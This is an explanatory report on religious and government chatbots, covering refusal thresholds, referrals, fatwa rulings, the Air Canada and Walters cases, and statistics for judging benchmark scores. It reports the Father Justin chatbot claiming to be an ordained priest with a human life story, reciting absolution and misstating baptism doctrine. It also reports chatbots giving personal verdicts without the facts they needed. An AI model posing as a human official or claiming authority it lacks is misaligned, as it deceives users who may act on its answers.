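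The formula scores every refusal as zero, but a refusal can do harm, as when a parent misses out on a benefit or a worried believer turns to a worse chatbot. It can also do good by sending the user to someone who knows. If a refusal is worth v points, the threshold becomes (λ + v) ÷ (1 + λ). With λ at 9, the threshold falls to 70% if a refusal is worth −2 points and rises to 95% if it is worth half a point. A service with a good referral can therefore justify refusing more often.

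### Partial answers, clarifying questions and referrals

The Government Digital Service (GDS) would rather its chatbot give a partial answer that acknowledges its limits, or no answer, than a misleading one. A partial answer should name what is missing, as in "This page covers tips but not service charges," so that the user doesn't mistake part of a rule for the whole. GDS tracks how often the chatbot answers, as well as how accurate and complete its answers are, so the team can't improve the accuracy and completeness figures unnoticed by making it refuse more questions.

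When a question is incomplete, a partial answer may be a guess about what the user meant. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) recommends refusing ambiguous questions, but if a chatbot can hold a conversation, it is usually better for it to ask for the missing detail. Atif and colleagues make this point about financial and social transactions, where a jurist who simply declined would be of little use. For example, no one can answer "Is this loan allowed?" without knowing the loan's terms.

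Models are particularly bad at noticing when a question lacks a detail they need to answer it. In HopRefusalBench, where asking for clarification counted as a success, they recognised only 1% to 12% of such questions, compared with 17% to 59% of questions with false premises. Common tests don't encourage improvement. IslamicFaithQA's grader classes a clarifying question as "not attempted", the same as "I don't know", and the benchmark's main score gives no credit for either. For common subjects, an operator could write the clarifying questions in advance, such as where a family will divide an estate or when a benefit claim began.

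A referral is best when the texts give the decision to a person, or when the user needs a judgment that no text supplies. Saudi Arabia's Fatwa Robot, as Elmahjub and colleagues describe it, answers only from fatwas that scholars have already verified and connects the user to a live scholar when a question goes beyond them. This arrangement leaves ijtihad to the people entitled to practise it, but it requires scholars to be on duty. Advice to "consult a qualified scholar" is much less helpful to someone who doesn't know one. A public body's chatbot can more easily name the office that decides and link to its contact page, but if it refers too many people, it will add to the telephone queues that officials hoped it would shorten.

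## Stating a rule, applying it to a case and acting in an office

Some questions need a referral because only certain people may decide them. Suppose a Catholic woman tells a chatbot that she married only because her father had threatened to throw her out of the house. Under Canon 1103 of the Code of Canon Law, a marriage is invalid if someone entered it because of force or grave fear. The table lists four ways the chatbot could respond, in order of the authority they require.

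| Act | In this case | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Quote | Give the words of canon 1103 | An accurate copy of the text in force |
| Explain | Say what the Church means by "grave fear" | Knowledge of how the Church interprets the canon |
| Apply | Tell the woman that the threat made her marriage invalid | Her full circumstances and the judgement to weigh them |
| Perform an official act | Declare the marriage null | Appointment as a judge in a Church court |

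A grader can check a quotation or an explanation against the corpus. Applying the canon also depends on facts outside the corpus, such as how old the woman was and whether she had anywhere else to go. A chatbot couldn't declare the marriage null, however much evidence or skill it had. Canon law presumes that a marriage is valid until someone proves otherwise, so the woman couldn't remarry in church based on a chatbot's answer, even if a Church court would have agreed with it.

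### Who speaks, who writes and who has the authority to act

In the essay *Footing* (1979), the sociologist Erving Goffman divided the role of speaker into three. The animator says the words, the author composes them, and the principal is the person or body whose position they state. If a press officer reads out a colleague's draft on behalf of a minister, the press officer is the animator, the colleague is the author and the minister is the principal.

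When software copies a paragraph of the Catechism into an answer, it is only the animator, and the Church is both author and principal. When a model explains the paragraph, it composes the words, but users will take the Church to be the principal. This is harmless if the explanation is accurate. But if a chatbot tells the woman "The Church considers your marriage invalid", it names the Church as principal although nobody in the Church has considered her marriage.

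An official act can fail for reasons that Goffman's roles don't explain. The Church composed the words a priest says to absolve someone of their sins, so a chatbot that recited them would have the right wording from the right author. In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the philosopher J. L. Austin identified what would be missing. He pointed out that some utterances, such as those used to name a ship, perform an act instead of describing one. They are neither true nor false, but they work only if there is an accepted procedure and the right person carries it out correctly, completely and in the right circumstances. Otherwise the utterance misfires, and the act is void. Austin imagined a passer-by who smashes the bottle against a new ship and names it the *Mr. Stalin*. The ship doesn't acquire the name, however well the passer-by performs the ceremony.

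Who can act in an office depends on the institution, and some institutions can give that role to a machine. The United Kingdom's Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make decisions about benefits if an official is responsible for operating it. GOV.UK Chat has no such role, so if it told a user "I award you Carer's Allowance", the user would not receive the allowance. Parliament could change that by passing a law. The Catholic Church, by contrast, does not believe it has the power to let a machine absolve sins.

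### How a fatwa differs from a general ruling

A school's general ruling covers a type of case, whereas a fatwa answers one person's question. Many jurists hold, for example, that a husband's declaration of divorce has no effect if he was too angry to know what he was saying. A chatbot could report that ruling accurately. But if a wife asks a mufti (a jurist who gives fatwas) whether she is still married, the mufti has to find out what her husband said, what state he was in and whether he had divorced her before. A chatbot usually gets only one spouse's account. Dar al-Ifta's *E-Fatwa in the AI Age*, from Egypt's state fatwa office, points out that such investigations need information from both spouses.

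In *Resolving Family Issues*, Egypt's Grand Mufti, Nazir Ayyad, says that someone who asks for a ruling on their marriage may need mediation or counselling instead. He fears that if a chatbot declares a divorce effective or a spouse sinful, the user may act on it immediately. Qatar University cites a conference recommendation against relying on AI to issue fatwas, and similarly argues that a mufti has to know the questioner's circumstances and intentions because the answer depends on them.

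Local custom can also change the answer. Suppose a couple agree on the dower, the payment a husband owes his wife, but not on when he must pay it. Jurists may look to custom for the date, so a fatwa that was right for a couple in one city may be wrong in another. Dar al-Ifta's *Using AI applications to obtain fatwas* quotes the thirteenth-century jurist al-Qarafi, who held that it is ignorant to apply a custom-based ruling after the custom has changed. This is a problem for systems that retrieve old fatwas, such as Fanar-Sadiq. Even an authentic fatwa, reported exactly, may depend on facts about the original questioner that don't hold for the user.

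Applying a rule is different from performing an official act. A fatwa is an opinion, and a judge may decide the case differently. A mufti who tells a wife that her marriage has ended is applying the law to what has already happened, whereas a judge's decree of dissolution itself ends the marriage.

### What GPT-4o reported about yoga

In *Digital Authority and Islamic Legal Reasoning*, Jan (2026) compared 14 published fatwas on yoga with the answers ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, gave about them in June 2025. The fatwas came from scholars and institutions in countries including Egypt, Indonesia, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Some forbid yoga because of its Hindu origins, while others allow it as exercise without the chanting and meditation. Jan asked one plain question about each fatwa, such as what the Indonesian scholars' council had ruled, and counted the answer as accurate if its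 conclusion matched the fatwa's.

ChatGPT was right about six of the 14. All eight errors made the ruling more permissive than Jan judged the fatwa to be.

| What went wrong | Number of fatwas |
|---|---|
| Said that the scholar or institution had not ruled on yoga, and guessed that it would allow it | 3 |
| Cited the right source but reported a more permissive ruling | 3 |
| Cited an unrelated fatwa about cupping as a fertility treatment | 1 |
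| Relied on a news article, Reddit and Wikipedia | 1 |

ChatGPT listed Muhammad Salih al-Munajjid among the scholars who had not addressed yoga by name, although his fatwa forbidding all forms of yoga had over 345,000 views. It also said that another scholar, Assim al-Hakeem, allows yoga, but linked to a video in which he forbids it. As support, it quoted a different scholar with the same surname, and so misidentified the principal, in Goffman's sense.

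The score of six out of 14 may be too low. According to Jan's summary, IslamWeb, a fatwa website, forbids traditional yoga but says that a version without the religious elements may be permissible, though not recommended. Jan marked ChatGPT wrong for reporting that such a version is permissible. Jan's summary also says that Dar al-Ifta accepts the physical movements but forbids the use of the word "yoga". ChatGPT's answer that Dar al-Ifta permits purely physical yoga was at least partly right, though it left out the objection to the word. If both answers counted as accurate, the score would be eight out of 14.

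Jan concludes that ChatGPT has a systematic bias towards permissiveness. The sample exaggerates this bias. By Jan's summaries, seven of the 14 fatwas forbid yoga outright, and a wrong conclusion about an outright ban can only be too permissive. Five of the eight errors concerned those seven fatwas. The three guesses are better evidence of a bias, because ChatGPT assumed permission each time when it could have admitted that it didn't know. But these are three answers on one subject from a model that newer ones have replaced.

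The study is presented as a comparison of AI-generated and human fatwas, but it tested only whether ChatGPT could report a ruling. No question described a person's circumstances. For example, ChatGPT correctly reported that Singapore's Islamic council allows yoga for health if people remove the chants, meditation and spiritual symbols, but this doesn't show how well it would apply that ruling. To test application, a researcher could describe a Muslim woman whose only local yoga class ends with a chant, and ask whether she may attend and stay silent.

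### Tax answers that depend on missing facts

GDS designed GOV.UK Chat to point users to guidance instead of giving advice. In May 2026 the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), part of Britain's Chartered Institute of Taxation, tested it on common tax questions. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that the chatbot directly answered the questions that gave personal details.

One tester told a chatbot they had a £33,000 pension and asked about repaying the winter fuel payment, which helps older people with heating costs. The chatbot replied that they could keep it. People have to repay it if their total taxable income is over £35,000, so the answer was right only if the tester had no more than £2,000 of other taxable income.

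The reply went on to suggest checking whether the user's income was over the threshold, and linked to the correct guidance, but LITRG worries that people will read only the first line. A better first line would be "You can keep the payment if your total taxable income, including your £33,000 pension, is £35,000 or less." This is true for every user, and a grader can check it against the guidance without knowing anything about the person who asked. Users would still have to add up their income, and for those who would find that difficult, the chatbot could ask what other income they have and do the sum.

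Another tester asked whether capital gains tax would be due if someone gave a house to their sister. The chatbot said it wouldn't. But the law generally treats a gift as a sale at market value, so someone who bought a house for £150,000 and gave it away when it was worth £250,000 would usually have a gain of £100,000, even though they received no money. They may still owe nothing, for instance if the house had always been their main home. In the heating case, the chatbot stated the right rule but answered before it had the facts. Here it left out the rule that decides the question, so asking for more facts wouldn't have helped.

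The chatbot did better when a tester asked whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest needed to file a tax return. It gave the relevant threshold, £10,000 of savings income, explained that £5,000 was below it, and warned that other circumstances could still require a return.

LITRG found lower accuracy on tax than the 90% that the government reports across all subjects. The comparison is uncertain because LITRG doesn't state how many questions it asked and acknowledges that its sample was much smaller. The examples are more useful than the score, because they show that an instruction not to give advice doesn't stop a chatbot from applying rules. Telling someone "No, you do not need to give back" the payment is a judgement about that person's money, even if the service calls it information.

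### Father Justin's two days as a priest

Catholic Answers, an American group that explains and defends Catholic teaching, launched an AI app called Father Justin on 23 April 2024. Users spoke into a microphone, and a bearded figure in clerical dress answered in front of a view of the basilica at Assisi. Gina Christian (2024) reported in *AI ‘priest’ sparks more backlash than belief* that the group, when announcing the launch, stressed that the app was no substitute for a priest and said it was confident users would not mistake the app for a human being.

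The character claimed to be a priest from the start. The Pillar's *I just have to take my lumps* reports that it told a journalist it had been ordained for 25 years and belonged to the Diocese of Assisi. Jon Sorensen, the group's chief operating officer, said staff had probably written much of this life story because a detailed character helps keep a model within limits. Here the detail probably had the opposite effect, because if the instructions describe a priest and a user begins a confession, the most likely continuation is what a priest would say.

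When The Pillar's journalist asked Father Justin to hear a confession, it did so, gave spiritual guidance and a penance, and recited the words of absolution. When Christian asked whether it could forgive sins, it said that it could, as a Catholic priest, but when Christian asked it directly to hear a confession, it declined, saying the sacrament "requires a personal encounter". The difference may have come from the phrasing or from chance. Catholic Answers was also fixing faults as users reported them, so its staff may have changed the instructions between the two conversations.

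The journalist from The Pillar also asked whether a baby could be baptised with Gatorade, a sports drink, in an emergency, and Father Justin said yes.

Catholic Answers withdrew the title "Father" the day after the launch. In *Just “Justin” for Now* (2024), the group's president, Christopher Check, announced that a lay character would replace the priest. He said the group had chosen a priest to convey knowledge and authority, and had not expected anyone to "seek sacramental absolution from a computer graphic". *Catholic Answers ‘no less resolved’ to use AI after ‘Father Justin’ brouhaha* (Christian, 2024) reports that the avatar stopped responding at about 5 p.m. Eastern time on 24 April and came back a few hours later in a button-down shirt.

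The new character still claims to have lived a human life. In Al-Sibai's *Catholic Group Defrocks AI Priest After It Gave Strange Answers*, Justin denies ever having been a priest but calls itself a lay theologian who has "dedicated [its] life to studying" the faith. In the same reply, it admits to being an AI.

The Gatorade answer and the absolution were different kinds of failure. The Gatorade answer misstated doctrine. Canon 849 requires baptism with true water, so a grader could mark the answer wrong, and the developers could correct it by giving the model that canon. The Church lets anyone baptise in an emergency, even someone who isn't a Christian, so the error had nothing to do with the chatbot's lack of ordination. The danger was that a parent might follow the advice.

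The absolution could have been correct in every word and still had no effect. Canon 965 allows only a priest to absolve, and canon 966 also requires the priest to have permission to hear confessions. Outside some exceptions, such as danger of death, even a priest without that permission could not absolve anyone by reciting the formula. This is what Austin calls a misfire, because the procedure exists but the wrong speaker has used it.

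In *A Disembodied Gospel*, Jim Morin, an American priest, imagines a patient, compassionate confessor chatbot that has mastered moral theology and canon law and has the approval of the Vatican's doctrine office and the local bishop. It still could not absolve anyone. Morin's reason is that the sacrament requires a physical encounter between people, through which God's love reaches the penitent. Morin extends this argument to homilies and even parish bulletins, where it is much weaker. A bulletin's effect does not depend on who wrote it, so parishioners can rely on a chatbot's Mass times if they are correct.

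Catholic Answers had tested the app for months, partly with questions from callers to its radio programme, who rarely ask for absolution. The chatbot, Father Justin, was also good at answering questions about doctrine. A writer for The Lamp spent two hours trying to trap it on subjects such as papal heresy and the Second Vatican Council, and found no serious fault in its answers. A high score for doctrinal accuracy would not have shown the developers how the app would respond to a confession.

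Check told Christian that some users were trying to trick the app, and that anybody could see it was not a real priest. Both points are fair. People who seek an absolution as a joke won't believe in it, and Austin would have compared the recital to an actor's lines on a stage. But Catholic Answers chose the character's costume so that users would take it seriously on doctrine, and could not reasonably expect all of them to stop doing so when they mentioned their sins.

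A filter that blocked the words "I absolve you" would also block a correct answer to someone who asked what a priest says in confession. The words are the same whether the chatbot quotes them or uses them as if it could give absolution, so it has to recognise what the user wants. Developers can test this by having people confess to the chatbot, ask it to perform their wedding or ask for a blessing. They can also avoid encouraging such requests by not making the chatbot look like a priest.

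### Dar al-Ifta's rulings on AI

Catholics broadly agree that a machine cannot absolve. Muslim authorities have had to decide whether a machine may apply the law, which is a harder question because a fatwa does not have the kind of effect a sacrament has. Dar al-Ifta ruled on the question after someone wrote that they often put legal questions to AI applications. According to the Arabic text, *حكم استخدام تطبيقات الذكاء الاصطناعي (AI) في الاستفتاء*, Ayyad issued the fatwa on 22 September 2025. It holds that Muslims may use AI in general but may not rely on AI applications to obtain a fatwa.

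The ruling gives two kinds of reason, the first of which concerns performance. Dar al-Ifta argues that AI answers may be wrong or contradict established rulings, that they follow no sound method of deriving law, and that no current application can take account of time, place and circumstances as well as a human can. Better models would weaken these objections, which the fatwa bases on what programs can do so far.

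The fatwa's other reasons concern standing, which software would not gain by becoming more accurate. A mufti must be a Muslim who is legally accountable, upright and trustworthy. The fatwa cites the medieval scholar Ibn al-Salah for the rule that nobody may rely on someone who lacks these qualities, however learned. Ayyad's essay puts more weight on this argument and stresses that AI does not bear a mufti's responsibility.

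In January 2026, Dar al-Ifta also ruled against relying "independently or entirely" on AI interpretations of the Qur'an, according to Aaj TV's *Egypt’s Fatwa Authority rules AI-based Quran interpretation impermissible* (2026). In Ata's *Can Muslims use AI to interpret holy Quran?*, Ayyad explains that the aim is to protect the text from conjecture, and tells readers to consult established commentaries or trusted scholars instead.

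This ruling covers explaining a text as well as applying it, so it restricts chatbots at an earlier stage than the 2025 fatwa. A chatbot may still copy a verse and quote a recognised commentary on it, but even that involves some interpretation, since it has to choose which verse answers the question and which commentator to quote. The words "independently or entirely" allow for this, because a user who reads the chatbot's explanation and then checks the commentary has not relied on the chatbot alone.

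Dar al-Ifta also promotes technology for its own work. In June 2022 it launched FatwaPro, an app mainly for Muslims in Western countries. The app has since handled 6,740 fatwas, 3,470 of them in 2024. More than 60% of recent questions concerned family matters. *E-Fatwa in the AI Age* credits Dar al-Ifta with "leveraging AI", but doesn't say that AI writes the answers. In August 2025 Dar al-Ifta's international conference called for AI tools to serve fatwa work. According to *Egypt’s Grand Mufti Announces the Recommendations of the 10th International Fatwa Conference* (2025), it also wanted to warn the public about unreviewed AI applications.

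These positions are consistent if AI is an aid to study. Ayyad calls it a "servant of knowledge" that can find sources, translate them, summarise scholars' opinions and help people prepare a question for a mufti. Ayyad doesn't think it is necessarily wrong for a teenager to ask a chatbot a religious question, as long as they consult a qualified person about anything serious. One of Ayyad's advisers, Mustafa Abdel Karim, compares relying on ChatGPT for a fatwa to seeking medical treatment from someone who isn't a doctor. Vetogate's *عالم أزهري يحذر من خطورة استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي في الإفتاء (فيديو)* (2026) reports that Abdel Karim still considers such tools useful for research.

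FatwaPro weakens the argument that chatbots know too little about the people they answer. A mufti in Cairo who uses it to answer a message from Toronto knows little more about the sender than a chatbot would, and both can ask further questions. The stronger argument against chatbots is that a mufti is qualified and is accountable for the answer.

Qualified people are also scarce. The 3,470 fatwas given through FatwaPro in 2024 average fewer than ten a day, whereas Fanar-Sadiq was used 1.9 million times in less than a year, or more than 5,000 times a day. FatwaPro is only one of Dar al-Ifta's services, and not every use of Fanar-Sadiq is a request for a ruling. But the gap is so large that many people will ask a machine regardless of what Dar al-Ifta rules. They can still use the answer for study rather than rely on it, for example by preparing for a conversation with a scholar.

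Some Muslim governments have gone further. *Chat GPMufti*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes a "Virtual Ifta" programme that Dubai's religious affairs department set up in 2019 to generate fatwas with AI. The government ended it within two years, when it turned to more commercial uses of AI. Egypt announced plans for an AI-enhanced fatwa system in January 2020, more than five years before Ayyad's ruling.

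### Who is responsible for a wrong answer

Because a chatbot can't answer for its words as a mufti or a priest does, responsibility has to fall on the operator, the user or both. The best-known ruling on this concerns Air Canada. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled, but it linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, flew and applied for the reduction, which Air Canada refused.

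In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The customer had to show that the airline owed a duty of care and carelessly gave inaccurate information, and that the customer lost money by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". In Goffman's terms, the airline was denying that it was the principal of words on its own website.

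The tribunal ruled against Air Canada despite the link to the correct page, as it saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. This finding should worry the many operators who rely on similar links, although the tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts.

In a later American case, *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for the company. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling money, and Walters sued for defamation. OpenAI won partly because ChatGPT had warned about possible errors, and the journalist had quickly established that the story was untrue and never published it. Moffatt, by contrast, had believed the chatbot and spent money. Air Canada was also describing its own policy, which a customer could expect it to know best, whereas OpenAI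 had no special knowledge of Walters.

On that reasoning, a government that explains its own benefits is closer to Air Canada than to OpenAI. Taxpayers may still find it hard to hold the government to a chatbot's answer. LITRG warns that taxpayers remain responsible for complying with the tax rules. English courts sometimes hold the tax authority to its statements, but under *R v Inland Revenue Commissioners, ex parte MFK Underwriting* (1989), the taxpayer must have disclosed all the relevant facts, and the statement must have been clear and free of relevant qualifications. The answer about the heating payment would probably fail both conditions, because the user had mentioned only a pension and the chatbot had added that they should check their income.

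A disclaimer can protect an operator in court and prompt a careful user to check the answer. It does much less for someone who reads only the first line or, like some users in the first GOV.UK Chat trial, trusts the name on the service and dismisses the warning. It also can't change whether a service is stating a rule, applying it to a case or acting in an office. Sorensen told The Pillar that Catholic Answers had put disclaimers "all over" Father Justin, but the chatbot still recited an absolution. If a service warns that it doesn't issue fatwas and then tells a wife that she is divorced, it has still given her a verdict on her marriage.

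Stating the conditions an answer depends on is more useful than adding a general warning. From "This assumes that your pension is your only income", the user can see which fact could change the result, while "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to every reply and doesn't help the user decide what to check. A stated condition also makes it easier to work out afterwards whether the chatbot misstated the rule or the user left something out.

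Settling that question requires a record of the conversation. Moffatt kept a screenshot of the chatbot's reply, and LITRG advises users of GOV.UK Chat to take screenshots too. An operator could provide the record by letting users download each answer with its date, the question and the passages the model received.

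## Measuring fidelity with test questions and judges

An operator can measure how often a chatbot misstates its corpus by asking it questions and comparing the replies with answers experts have prepared. The score depends on who chose the questions, who wrote the reference answers and how the graders read the replies, so two careful tests of the same chatbot can give quite different results.

### Questions, reference answers and grades

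The best test questions are ones users have already asked, in their own words. People who write questions while reading the corpus tend to borrow its vocabulary, which makes the right passage easier to find, and they rarely ask about anything the corpus leaves out. Real users of a tax chatbot misspell words, forget to mention their income and ask about rules that don't exist.

For each question, an expert searches the corpus and writes a reference answer that lists the required points, any exceptions and the supporting passages. If the corpus doesn't address the question or leaves the decision to a person, the expert notes this in the reference answer. Another expert should repeat the search, because even the US Department of Labor's lawyers missed provisions in their own tables.

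A reference answer that cites no passage is hard to defend. One IslamicFaithQA question asks for the main objective of training oneself to love doing good, and the reference answer is true happiness. A model replied that the aim was to form a habit of good deeds, improve one's character, earn rewards and help society. The judge marked this wrong, and Bhatia and colleagues present the case as proof that the benchmark catches subtle errors. But the question may have several good answers, and the published answer cites no text that would settle it.

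Graders should report correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. In Arabic, Qwen3-4B answered 15.8% of the IslamicFaithQA questions correctly and gpt-oss-20b 15.9%, so the two models would look equally good in a table of correct answers. But Qwen3-4B answered 45.3% of the questions wrong, while gpt-oss-20b answered only 22.6% wrong because gpt-oss-20b refused far more often.

### Why multiple-choice scores are too high

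Many benchmarks avoid grading written answers by using multiple-choice questions, so guessing raises a model's score. A model that knows 60% of the answers and picks at random among four options for the rest will score about 70%.

The options in a multiple-choice test can also give clues to the right answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a widely used test with ten options per question, where guessing would score 10%. On the older MMLU, which has four options, it scored 39%, compared with 25% for guessing. A language model wrote many of MMLU-Pro's wrong options, and machine-written options seem to be easier to tell from the right one. A model that also sees the question may not use these clues, but we can't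 tell from its score whether it did.

For a service that answers the public, the bigger problem is that recognising a ruling is easier than stating it. Gemini 3 Pro got at least 97% on every type of Qur'an question in the multiple-choice *IslamicMMLU*, but 56.6% on IslamicFaithQA, which isn't multiple choice. The format explains only part of the gap, because IslamicFaithQA also covers harder subjects such as inheritance and includes only the hardest items from any source that rated difficulty.

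Multiple-choice questions also can't show whether a model would refuse to answer, because the options usually don't include a refusal. A test could offer "the texts do not say" as an option, but this would prompt the model with a possibility that an ordinary user's question doesn't mention.

### How far graders agree

Free answers need a grader, and people who grade the same answers often disagree. The simplest measure is the percentage of answers on which two graders agree, but some of that agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa removes the luck:

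κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders each pass 60% of the answers. If they graded at random, both would pass 36% and both would fail 16%, so they would agree on 52%. If they actually agree on 79%, kappa is (0.79 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or about 0.56. If each passed 90% of the answers, chance agreement would be 82%, so 79% agreement would be below chance.

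IslamicFaithQA's judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with human graders on 79% of 200 answers. Bhatia and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.51 between the human annotators, usually considered moderate agreement. The two figures are not directly comparable because only kappa corrects for chance agreement. At the chance rate in the example above, a kappa of 0.51 would mean that the annotators agreed with one another on about 76% of the answers. GPT-4.1 may therefore be about as good a grader as another person, but the annotators did not share a clear standard.

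FiqhQA uses Krippendorff's alpha, which works from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha works with any number of graders. On a scale like FiqhQA's, which runs from 1 (wrong) to 3 (fully correct), it can also count a disagreement between 1 and 3 as worse than one between 2 and 3. Atif and colleagues calculated alpha from 96 answers, half in each language.

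| Graders compared | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o and people | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku and people | 0.73 | 0.46 |

If graders choosing at random would disagree on half the answers, an alpha of 0.82 means disagreement on 9% of them and an alpha of 0.69 means disagreement on about 16%. Atif and colleagues follow the convention that an alpha of 0.8 or more is reliable and one from 0.667 to 0.8 supports only tentative conclusions. Only the two people grading in English reached 0.8. In Arabic, GPT-4o agreed with the human graders almost as well as they agreed with each other, so clearer grading rules would have helped more than replacing GPT-4o with more people.

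These disputes matter most when systems score nearly the same. On FiqhQA's Arabic questions, GPT-4o and Fanar each answered 28% fully correctly, and Gemini 26%. There is too much disagreement about the grades to rank the three on a two-point gap, or to conclude that retrieval helped ALLaM, which gained one point from it on IslamicFaithQA. Grading problems are less likely to explain Qwen3-4B's 27-point gain, because a judge would have had to treat its earlier and later answers very differently.

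### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

A judge with the same error rates for every system can still distort their scores. Suppose it passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. A system that is right 60% of the time will score 0.9 × 60 + 0.2 × 40, or 62%. One that is right 64% of the time will score 64.8%, so the real gap of 4 points shrinks to 2.8.

If people have graded a sample, an operator can estimate the judge's error rates and undo the distortion. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the formula:

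true score = (judge's score + s − 1) ÷ (r + s − 1)

Here r is the share of right answers that the judge passes, and s is the share of wrong answers that it fails. In the example, (0.62 + 0.8 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) gives back 0.6.

The correction fails if the judge is stricter with one system than another. Suppose system A is right 60% of the time and system B 63%. The judge passes 90% of A's right answers but only 80% of B's, perhaps because B's are long and full of conditions, and it passes 10% of the wrong answers from each. A then appears to score 58% and B about 54%, which ranks the less accurate system first.

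*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can happen in practice, using a comparison of two small models on biology questions. Fiedler rates a judge by r + s − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. One judge scored 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's. Applying one model's correction to both could produce a confident but wrong ranking. People therefore need to grade some answers from every system in a comparison.

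Judges grade much more accurately when given a reference answer. On mathematics questions, Chandak and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3's agreement with the true grades rose from 0.72 to 0.98, on a measure similar to kappa, when it was given the right answer. Even a model with 1.7 billion weights reached 0.97. But a mathematical answer is short and either matches or doesn't, whereas a ruling may have four conditions, and a judge has to notice if an answer leaves one out.

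### What the number of questions can show

Even with perfect grading, a test covers only some of the questions that people might ask. If a chatbot gets 90 out of 100 randomly chosen questions right, its true rate could plausibly be from 83% to 94%. This is a 95% interval, so intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95 of every 100 such tests. The interval narrows with the square root of the number of questions, so halving its width takes about four times as many.

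A system that makes serious mistakes can also get a perfect score by chance. If it makes them at rate e, its chance of answering n questions without one is (1 − e)ⁿ. At a rate of 1%, that chance is about 5% for 300 questions. As a rule of thumb, a test of n questions with no errors rules out only rates above about 3 ÷ n. Showing that a chatbot invents a ruling less than once in 1,000 answers would take about 3,000 questions with no invented rulings.

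An operator comparing two systems should ask both the same questions and look at those that only one got right. Suppose one system scores 90 out of 100 and the other 86, with nine questions that only the higher-scoring system got right and five that only the other did. A fair coin tossed 14 times would land heads at least nine times in about one trial out of five, so the higher score is very weak evidence of a better system.

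### When the developer chooses the questions

All these calculations assume that the test questions are a random sample of the questions the conclusion covers. If developers choose the test questions, they may pick subjects that their corpus covers well, even without meaning to. They may also fix each fault the test reveals and rerun the same test. The score then rises, but answers to other questions may not improve.

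The Catholic Faithfulness Index (2026) comes from the developer of TrueCatholic AI, one of the products it ranks. It discloses this conflict of interest, publishes every question, grading rule and penalty, and argues that replication will reveal any bias in the scoring. Replication would expose a false score but not a biased choice of questions, because anyone who runs the same questions with the same rules will reproduce the bias. Publishing the questions does let critics examine and object to them, but it also lets developers train their models on them.

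Independent testers can ask too few questions to measure fidelity reliably. Wadsworth (2026) reports in *AI and Benchmarks* that The Gospel Coalition, an American evangelical organisation, put seven of the most-Googled questions about Christianity to seven AI platforms, and that Christian scholars helped grade the answers by hand. Popular questions are a sensible choice because errors on them reach the most people, but a platform that answered all seven well could still fail on about a third of similar questions.

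### Mentioning religion, sharing its values and reporting its texts

Several well-publicised tests of AI and religion measure whether a model mentions faith or whether its advice agrees with a faith's values, rather than fidelity. Suppose someone asks how to forgive a friend, and a chatbot advises prayer because "paragraph 2267 of the Catechism requires it". The reply mentions religion, and many Christians would agree with the advice, but it misreports its source, because paragraph 2267 is about the death penalty. *JaleesBench* (2026), a test of AI assistants as spiritual company, similarly distinguishes between knowing a tradition, bringing up religion unprompted and showing moral character.

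The AllFaith Benchmark measures how often models mention religion in their answers. It comes from the Consortium for Evaluation of Faith and Ethics in AI (CEFE-AI), a group of researchers from Brigham Young University (BYU), Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) took most of the benchmark's questions from real ChatGPT conversations. The questions concern subjects such as grief, marriage and honesty, and do not ask about religion. A judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gives full marks to any answer that names a faith, a practice such as prayer or a figure such as a rabbi. Across 27 models and 150 questions, the average score was 0.084, so about one answer in twelve mentioned religion.

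That rate partly reflects how the researchers chose the questions. They began with 343, asked 1,125 Americans whether they would expect an answer to refer to religion, and kept the 150 on which people's expectations and the models' behaviour differed most. The rate for all 343 was probably higher. Respondents' average rating was about 3 out of 5, which meant "maybe", although BYU announced that most people expect religious perspectives in answers to ethical questions. The survey asked about answers in a conversation between two ordinary people, and someone who expects a friend to mention God may not want a chatbot to.

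The AllFaith benchmark doesn't check whether a model's claims about religion are true, as Wingate and colleagues state. In an example from CEFE-AI (2026), a long answer about happiness gets 5.0 because it refers to Buddhism. In the benchmark's paper, GPT-5.4 scores zero for saying that the universe is about 13.8 billion years old without mentioning creation. A church's chatbot could get a perfect score by quoting a prophet by name in every reply, even if every quotation were wrong.

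Gloo, an American technology company that serves churches, measures how well language models agree with Christian values, using 807 questions in seven areas of life, including health, money, relationships and faith. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) describes grading the models under two standards, one general and one Christian. Under the Christian standard, judge models play Christian experts and give higher scores to answers that draw on Scripture and Christian moral reasoning. In December 2025, 20 models averaged 78 under the general standard and 61 under the Christian one. On questions about faith, the averages were 79 and 48.

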